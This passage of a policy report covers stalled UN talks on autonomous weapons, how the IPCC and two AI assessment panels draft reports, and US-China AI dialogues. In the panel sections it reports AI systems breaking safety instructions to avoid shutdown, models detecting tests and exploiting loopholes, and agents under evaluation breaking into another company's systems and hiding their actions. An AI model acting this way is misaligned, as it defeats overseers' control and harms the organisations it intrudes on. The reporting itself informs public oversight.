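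The withdrawals are a more direct setback. In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions ban. Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland then left the landmine ban between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, and they argued that they could not give up a means of slowing an invasion while Russia kept it. Ukraine, which cannot complete a withdrawal while at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the landmine treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension. Burkhalter (2026), writing for the Swiss broadcaster's international service, thought that opening talks on autonomous weapons would show that governments could still agree to limit some arms.

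### Autonomous weapons from 2014 to September 2026

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts open to all of them. The group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019 but not on whether to write new law. Most countries wanted to negotiate at the 2021 review conference (Human Rights Watch, 2021), but they got only a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures during ten days in 2022. The Arms Control Association blamed this outcome on a handful of states, notably Russia and the United States (*Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*).

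In 2023 the parties became a little more specific and asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so governments that disagreed about binding rules could work on the same draft. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote that draft in 2024 from states' proposals. Delegates called it the rolling text because he kept revising it. The group spent most of its 30 meeting days over three years on this single negotiating text, a type of document also used at the Law of the Sea conference.

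Support for turning the text into a treaty grew. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that Brazil, speaking for 42 states in September 2025, called the text a sufficient basis for negotiations. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria brought the number to 46 in November, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?*. The number had passed 70 by September 2026.

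On 4 September, the last day of the group's mandate, diplomats still doubted that it would agree on anything. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) attributed their doubts to opposition from the United States and Russia. The group adopted a report by consensus that day, but Austria complained at a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and had important paragraphs deleted (transcript in United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

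The report at least defines the weapons. According to the Japanese newspaper account 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), it describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention, unless the person planning or carrying out the attack has chosen the specific target and the time. The definition would therefore cover a drone that patrols an area and attacks any tank it finds, but not one that flies to a tank its pilot has picked out.

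The report also says that commanders should limit how long, where and against what kinds of target such a weapon operates, and be able to stop it where feasible. States should guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much, and people remain responsible for what the weapon does. These provisions mostly spell out existing international humanitarian law, which requires armies to spare civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes that law, had wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that behave unpredictably. According to 日本時事新聞, the ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support but did not reach the final text.

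### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, was to make the next decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the *Guardian*, says that 50 states called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate. The next day Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days of negotiations in each of two years and a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, describes that plan. The United States instead proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the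 end of 2029 and a final report in 2031.

The conference began with a dispute about procedure. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They continued anyway, but held the crucial negotiations in private and excluded several non-member countries. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair in protest.

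A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, then follows the mandate through its successive drafts:

| Time | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | "Negotiate" a "protocol" by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" | Square brackets around all the operative parts |
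| Friday afternoon | A "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | New rules only "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | A treaty becomes likely instead of certain |
| Later that night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption disappears |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The text no longer mentions binding rules |
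| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" disappear |

On Friday afternoon nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework for protocols, and delegates soon dropped the word "framework". The majority then gave up one point at a time. By about 2 a.m. it no longer insisted on a treaty and asked only that governments negotiate something containing prohibitions. Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The conference adopted the final version shortly before 5 a.m.

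The verb is probably the least important of these losses. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, at Russia's initiative, set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and that committee negotiated a full treaty. But its mandate was for a convention, while the Geneva mandate is only for an instrument and no longer requires that instrument to prohibit anything.

The expert group will meet for ten days a year in 2027 and 2028, starting on 1 March. It must then recommend, by consensus, what legal form the text should take and whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. A state that objects can block the recommendation in 2028 and the protocol afterwards.

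The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that the glass was half full or half empty (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). The ICRC regretted that the parties had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The Swiss view is reasonable if the mandate is compared with earlier ones, since the parties asked for "possible measures" in 2021, "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and an instrument in 2026. But this progress took five years, and the parties have still not decided whether the instrument will be legally binding.

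### Who objected and why

The final document does not name the states that objected, so the evidence comes from states' earlier papers and from people at the talks. Russia set out its position in September. It considers existing humanitarian law fully applicable to weapons that use AI, sees no convincing reason for further restrictions, and wants each state to decide how to keep its weapons under human control. It also expects autonomous weapons to reduce harm to civilians. In November, its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorized negotiations of any kind. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again citing the *Guardian*, quotes diplomats who accused Russia of deliberate filibustering.

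The United States, by contrast, argued in its working paper that governments could revise a non-binding text as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It denied that anyone had shown a need for new legal limits. In September it had also asked for more time and for specialist subgroups, because questions such as when to review a modified weapon remained open. The same diplomats said that the American delegation, unlike the Russian one, was looking for a compromise. The 2:00 wording left the legal form open, which the United States could probably have accepted, so Russia seems to have forced the last concession alone.

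Other governments are harder to classify. Israel opposes binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). India wants more time to deliberate and does not want to stigmatise new technology. China expressed some willingness to accept a protocol, though it had abstained in October when a General Assembly committee voted on a call for negotiations. The *Guardian* counted France and Germany among the 50 states that demanded a negotiating mandate in October. A month later, it counted them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. France said in September that the mandate could be for negotiations, but that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus, which is compatible with both reports. The United States also said that human control of autonomous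 weapons had come up in talks between Presidents Trump and Xi that same week.

The size of the majority depends on what is counted. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of 98 halfway through the conference, but the legal news site Jurist describes those states as supporting negotiations or merely being open to them. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that the campaign also counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument in general and about a dozen opposed. Some of the 130 are not parties to the CCW and had no say in Geneva.

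### The veto and the absent powers

Critics of the consensus rule point out that about 100 governments wanted binding rules, yet Russia could still remove a verb at 3:30 a.m. As with seabed mining, the rule also favours governments that lose little from deadlock, in this case those already building the weapons. The majority has a reason to keep conceding as a deadline approaches, because the talks end if the conference does not agree on a mandate. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said on the last day that they could not leave empty-handed.

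Defenders reply that agreement among states without the weapons is easy and changes little. Japan, South Korea, India and Britain told the September meeting that the CCW was the right forum, and several of them stressed that the main military powers belonged to it. North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. 日本時事新聞 argues that if none of them joined a treaty, it would restrain Japan without restricting its neighbours' weapons.

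The choice between a weak rule that every state accepts and a strict treaty that some reject depends largely on how much of the harm the states outside the treaty cause. Suppose the weak rule would prevent 10 per cent of the harm a weapon does, and the strict treaty would prevent 90 per cent of the harm done by the states that joined. If the states that stay out cause 70 per cent of the harm, the strict treaty prevents 27 per cent of the total (90 per cent of the remaining 30) and is the better choice. If they cause 95 per cent, it prevents only 4.5 per cent, and the weak rule is better. The two are equal when the absent states cause about 89 per cent. The strict treaty does better still if it also restrains states outside it, and worse if members leave because those states are not restrained.

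In the 1990s many countries made, sold or laid landmines, and most of them joined the ban. States outside it changed their behaviour too. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and the United States, which never joined, has used hardly any since the Gulf War of 1991. For two decades the defenders of consensus were largely wrong about landmines. Then Russia laid mines across Ukraine, the United States sent Ukraine some of its own in 2024, and five members on Russia's border left the ban. They argued, as defenders of consensus had, that a ban is hard to keep when the likely enemy has not accepted it.

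But bringing a power into a weaker agreement did not restrain it either. Russia accepted the CCW's amended mine protocol in 2005, yet in Ukraine investigators have reported Russian booby traps attached to corpses, which the protocol forbids. The landmine record therefore supports the critics more than the defenders, at least while members feel reasonably safe from non-members.

Autonomous weapons differ from mines in ways that favour defenders of the consensus rule. Generals in rich countries could give up anti-personnel mines without losing much, but they are building their future forces around autonomous systems. Inspectors can count and blow up a stock of mines, but they cannot tell by looking at a drone whether a person or its software will choose the target, and an army could change that with a software update. A few powers also do much of the most advanced development. However, cheap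 armed drones are spreading to many smaller armies, and a ban that most of those armies joined could still prevent much harm.

### Routes after Geneva

Article 8 of the convention offers one little-used way around a veto on starting negotiations. A majority of the parties can have the UN convene a conference on an additional protocol, with all states invited. Panama raised this option in September. A state could still veto the resulting protocol, because the conference must adopt it in the same manner as the original convention, which means by consensus.

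The UN General Assembly can decide by vote. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* describes it as a more flexible venue, where governments can apply moral and political pressure. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Belarus and Israel voted against. The resolution leaves the talks in Geneva, but the Assembly could convene its own conference. It did so for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states approved in 2017 and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

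The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is a more encouraging precedent. Governments negotiated it at a UN conference under a consensus rule, so the major exporters helped write it. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the finished text in March, its supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained and then joined in 2020. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could similarly let the military powers shape a draft in the expert group until 2028 and then put it to a vote. That would work only if the draft were worth adopting, and Russia and the United States can weaken it in the meantime.

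A treaty among like-minded states would be faster. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions and nuclear bans, told the *Guardian* that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Løvold concluded from the November outcome that states serious about protecting people would have to act elsewhere. Even the threat of a rival process might help in Geneva, as it did in 2007. But such a process needs a government to lead it, as Canada and Norway did, and enough others willing to follow. South Africa wants a clear mandate to negotiate, yet in September it warned against moving the talks out of the convention. A separate process would therefore probably attract well under 163 states.

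## Scientific panels on climate and on AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the consensus rule to agree on facts, whereas the governments that met in Geneva used it to bargain over what armies may do. Delegates from the IPCC's 195 member governments approve a summary of the science line by line, with the scientists who wrote it in the room. The two international bodies that now assess AI for governments omit this step. Their experts control the wording and can publish within months, but no government has formally agreed to what they write.

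### How the IPCC drafts a report

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its authors are volunteers who assess published research, and their reports are not binding. Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and the IPCC's Bureau, which the governments elect, chooses authors for their expertise and tries to balance regions, sexes and levels of experience. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change had 234 authors and cited more than 14,000 publications.

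The authors send a first draft to outside experts and a second to experts and governments. They must respond to every comment in writing, and review editors who did not write the chapter check that they do. Reviewers of the 2021 report sent about 78,000 comments. The IPCC later publishes the comments with the responses, so anyone can see what a government asked for and, if the authors refused, why.

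The report also includes a Summary for Policymakers, which condenses the chapters and is the only part most officials read. Governments "accept" the chapters as a whole without debating the wording, but to "approve" the summary, delegates must agree on every line.

### Line-by-line approval

At an approval session, one of the scientists who lead the report chairs the meeting and puts a sentence on a screen. Delegates ask what it means or propose changes. The scientists who wrote the relevant chapter then say whether the new wording still matches their findings. If the argument goes on too long, the chair sends the sentence to a smaller group of delegates and scientists and moves on to the next one. Once nobody objects to a sentence, the chair brings down the gavel to approve it.

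The authors have two main defences against bad wording. Each statement in the summary cites the chapter sections that support it, so a delegate cannot add a claim that the chapters do not contain. The authors also use a fixed vocabulary in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. A delegate who wants to replace one term with the other has to explain why the stated probability is wrong. These rules make it hard for governments to insert false statements, though they can still keep true ones out of the summary.

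The IPCC's consensus rule is slightly less strict than the one in the weapons talks. If a government still objects, the procedures allow delegates to record that government's differing view and approve the text anyway. Delegates usually prefer to reword the sentence or drop it.

### From "appreciable" to "discernible"

The best-known example comes from Madrid in November 1995, when delegates met to approve the summary of the IPCC's second assessment of climate science. Scientists had begun to find patterns of warming that matched model predictions for greenhouse gases and other pollution, but not natural variation. The draft summary described the human influence on climate as "appreciable". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both oil exporters, objected that the evidence was too uncertain. Participants later recalled trying more than two dozen adjectives before Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist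 who chaired the IPCC, suggested "discernible". The approved sentence reads: "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate."

"Appreciable" suggests an effect large enough to matter, while "discernible" means only that someone can detect it. The new word was weaker but arguably more accurate, because the studies had detected a pattern, and the same summary warned that scientists had limited ability to measure the size of the human contribution. The change also meant that two governments with strong reasons to deny the finding did not block it.

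The sentence later led to a dispute. Benjamin Santer, the American scientist who led the chapter behind it, revised the chapter after Madrid to respond to comments and match it to the summary. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review. Santer and his colleagues replied that the procedures required such revisions. The dispute shows a weakness of the method. When authors edit a long chapter to match a text that governments have negotiated, outsiders may suspect that politicians dictated the science, even if the edits are sound.

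Delegates later approved much stronger statements. The IPCC called it "likely" in 2001 that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and "very likely" in 2007. In 2021 the governments agreed that human influence on the warming was "unequivocal". The need for consensus may have delayed these changes to the summary, but it did not keep the summary from reflecting the evidence.

### What approval does to the text

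In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016) compared drafts with approved summaries and found that government review and approval usually made them longer, by 17 to 53 per cent in recent assessments. They followed one summary through the whole process and found that IPCC authors had made most of the changes before the delegates met, mainly for clarity and rigour. During the session, delegates added examples and qualifications and asked for more policy-relevant material. Several of the researchers had helped run that IPCC report, so they were not neutral, but others can check the changes they counted.

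Mach and colleagues also found exceptions. Summaries shrank where a subject was politically sensitive and delegates could not agree. The economist Robert Stavins, an author of the IPCC's 2014 report on cutting emissions, wrote in an open letter that delegates in Berlin removed almost three quarters of the summary's text on international cooperation because each government rejected whatever might harm its position in the climate negotiations. They also deleted figures showing emissions for countries grouped by income. Stavins suggested that the result was a summary *by* policymakers. The chapters kept the deleted material, but far fewer officials read them.

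Approval therefore seems to do little harm to statements about the atmosphere but considerable harm to statements that imply who should pay. In a report on AI, sentences about which countries own the computing power or which company caused an accident would probably be cut first.

All this effort is meant to give governments ownership of the text, since a government that has approved a sentence finds it harder, though not impossible, to dispute later. In October 2018 the governments approved a summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. At climate talks in Poland two months later, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. The American delegation had already said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

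### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, the main prize in computing, chairs the report. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published an interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), on 3 February 2026.

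For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the European Union, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated one member of an Expert Advisory Panel. The countries include China, India, Saudi Arabia and Britain, but not the United States, which took part in the first edition.

The nominees have much less power than IPCC delegates. They gave "technical feedback only", according to Bengio and colleagues, and the writers had full discretion over the content. About 30 writers produced drafts, which went to subject experts and then to the nominees, senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. Bengio, as chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text, but a disclaimer states that it does not necessarily represent his views or those of the contributors or supporting governments.

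The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten human survival, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts many such warnings. Having both makes it harder to dismiss the report as the work of one faction. The British government has more influence than any other, at least over how the work is organised. Its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, and the British Crown owns the copyright. The published procedure does not give the government a veto over the wording.

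The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly because a new UN panel was going to cover the wider field. It reports that safety tests before release have become less reliable because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models in 2025, but most such measures were voluntary.

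### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote on 26 August 2025. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They review existing research and write one report a year, plus shorter briefs when they see a need. Their reports may be relevant to policy but may not recommend policies. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, and therefore the autonomous weapons discussed in Geneva.

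The Secretary-General, António Guterres, ran an open call and recommended a single list of 40 people. No more than two could share a nationality or an employer, and all had to disclose conflicts of interest. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The list included two Americans and two Chinese. The General Assembly could only accept or reject the whole list, whereas the IPCC's governments elect a Bureau that chooses each report's authors.

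The General Assembly voted on the panel's appointment on 12 February 2026 because the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" and told the UN not to regulate or stifle a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing links to Russian state institutions. Britain supported the panel but urged its members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements among themselves.

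The American objection does not fit the panel's mandate well, because the panel may not recommend policy, let alone regulate. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what comes next, since the panel presents its report to an annual UN dialogue on AI governance. The vote still matters because most of the leading companies are American, and their government has rejected the body that assesses them.

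In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) claims "a broad consensus among its members" but does not expect any of the forty to endorse every point. Governments do not approve the text, and the UN staff who help draft it answer to the panel on its content. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic organisation, paid for the work.

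The panel and the Safety Report are also less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report, and the UN panel cites it for several of its main points. A government that reads the same conclusion in both should not count it as two separate findings.

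### What the panel found

The preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, warns above all that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or control it. The panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems and no scientific guarantee that an AI agent, a program that can plan and act by itself, will follow its instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down.

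Much of the report is about the concentration of AI development in a few countries and companies. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models of 2025. Meanwhile, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Language is another divide. A machine translation into Tigrinya, which several million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

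The panel was more cautious about jobs. One study found that employment among young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen about 15 per cent relative to other workers, but Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel concluded that institutions may influence the outcome and that the research is not yet conclusive. It also found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, but little evidence on whether they work.

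On 21 September the panel issued a more specific warning in its first brief, which examined an incident from that summer. AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside a laboratory. The panel blamed neglected basic security, but it was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about the future as evidence that AI will remain controllable.

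Under line-by-line approval, that brief would have needed the consent of the American government, which had opposed the panel and might not have wanted a UN text to name an American company. A second brief, in November, suggests that experts can respond to governments without giving them a veto. China and other developing countries had asked in February for more attention to building national capacity in AI. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* describes the panel's answer, that countries can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models themselves.

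### Ownership against speed

| Report | Work began | Published | Time taken | Governments' control of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, physical science | Early 2018 | August 2021 | About 42 months | Approve the summary line by line |
| AI Safety Report, interim | November 2023 | May 2024 | About 6 months | Nominees advise |
| AI Safety Report, first full edition | November 2023 | January 2025 | About 15 months | Nominees advise |
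| AI Safety Report, second edition | February 2025 | February 2026 | About 12 months | Nominees advise |
| UN panel, preliminary report | February 2026 | July 2026 | Under 5 months | None |

The IPCC's report is more than 2,000 pages long, compared with about 60 for the UN panel's. The UN panel's members first met in March, and held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online.

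Government approval took only a small part of the IPCC's 42 months. Governments received the final draft of the summary in May 2021 and approved it on 6 August, after a two-week session. Drafting and two rounds of review took most of the rest. An AI panel could therefore add a short government-approved summary without taking years over it. The larger danger is that governments with power over the text also gain power over the timetable. In 2024 and 2025, the IPCC's member governments repeatedly failed to agree on when their next set of reports should appear.

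The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued, agents could handle tasks 64 to about 1,450 times longer by the end of a 42-month assessment than at the start. Over the UN panel's four and a half months, the factor would be between 1.6 and 2.2. The trend may not last, but an AI report on the IPCC's schedule would describe systems no longer in use.

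### Evidence that dates quickly or stays inside companies

Some critics think that even the faster reports are too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who worked on the Safety Report, concedes that one annual report cannot keep up. The UN panel's figures are already old. In July it gave 45 per cent as the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very difficult questions. In November Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, although that model could use tools. The panel's example of agents disobeying instructions in order to avoid being shut down came from laboratories, but within twelve weeks the panel was writing about a break-in at a real company.

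The usual response to reports going out of date is to publish more often. Bengio's team issued two short updates between the full editions, in October and November 2025, and the UN panel can write a brief whenever it chooses. Some findings also stay current longer than others. A test score may be current for only a few months, while the finding that companies design most of the safety tests for their own models appeared in both 2026 reports. Governments can use such findings without knowing the latest score.

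The panel describes a deeper difficulty, which it calls an evidence dilemma. Governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is conclusive, it may be too late. Bengio and colleagues add that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. A panel cannot remove this dilemma, but it can tell governments how strong the evidence is at a given moment, as the IPCC does with its scale of probabilities, and leave them to decide how much they need.

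A harder objection to answer is that companies hold the most important evidence. Climate scientists can measure the air without an oil company's permission, but AI researchers often cannot examine a leading model unless its developer lets them. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so assurances of safety largely depend on the developers' goodwill. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all reviewed the Safety Report, but a reviewer may correct an error without revealing anything new. The UN panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and its founding resolution gives it no right to demand a company's records.

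Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since details of a dangerous capability could help criminals. The panel replies that trusted outside evaluators could have deeper access without publishing everything they see, as regulators of medicines and aircraft do. Some methods for detecting whether a model is being honest need data from inside the model, so outsiders cannot use them without such access. Recruiting engineers from competing firms, as the ozone treaty's panels do, would help little with an accident that only one company has seen. Governments would need to require companies by law to report such accidents. The European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems on its market to report serious incidents.

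## Unofficial and official talks between the United States and China on AI

Most of the companies that build the largest AI systems are American or Chinese, and in September 2026 the two governments agreed to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Before 2026, they had held only one formal meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Scholars and former officials from both countries had been meeting since 2019, and several points in the 2026 agreements resemble their earlier proposals, though there is little public evidence that the governments got those ideas from them.

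### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the two sides. In December 2020 they published a joint essay on the first meetings, where participants discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons and how people could keep control of them.

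The participants also found that they needed a shared vocabulary, and in 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms. The Chinese word *anquan*, for example, means both "safety" and "security", so an American who proposes talks on AI safety may seem to be proposing national security talks as well.

In *From Geneva*, Hass and Edelman (2026), two of the American participants, describe two more recent fears that both sides share: that terrorists or criminals will use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and that AI could draw the two countries into a war neither wants. Ryan Hass handled China policy in Barack Obama's White House, and David Edelman worked there on technology. Hass recalls that some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then the next would get a great deal done.

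Other unofficial talks have started since. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 Track 2 dialogues between China and the West, according to an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk by Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat. In one series, scientists meet and issue joint statements. Another, between Yale Law School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, deals with law and regulation.

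A separate Track 1.5 dialogue has existed since 2023 and covers the whole US-China relationship. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), its third meeting took place in Beijing on 25 August 2026. People from Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met an American group that included the New York-based Asia Society. They discussed AI, trade and political trust. Less than a month later, the two governments discussed AI in their trade talks for the first time. Officials could have used the Beijing meeting to try out ideas for those talks, but no published account of it shows that they did.

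### From Woodside to Lima

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed to hold government talks on AI. Their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

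Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, which left the two delegations with different ideas of what was on the agenda and what they could achieve. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* puts more weight on who attended. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. None of these bodies had authority over advanced AI models or the ability to test them. Hass's explanation fits the meeting itself better, but the Asia Society's helps to explain why no agency kept the channel going after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

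The 2024 talks had one result. In Lima on 16 November, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This political statement has no legal force or means of verification, and it covers only the final decision. A military could still use AI to interpret radar signals or recommend a target, and a president with six minutes to decide might have little choice but to rely on the AI's output. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at CISS, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines.

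### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that China's foreign ministry then announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, without giving its scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and might begin in four to eight weeks. The White House issued no matching statement on AI, according to the Asia Society. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a similar gap between the two governments' accounts of the whole summit, in which Washington promoted deals and Beijing a doctrine.

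The first session took about eighteen weeks to arrange. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying it was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. Economic officials meeting in New York discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

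After Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", or SI, wherever the Chinese one uses AI. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people, but Trump prefers it as a name for AI in general. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) does not use it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

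In New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, which he described in a television interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

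| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
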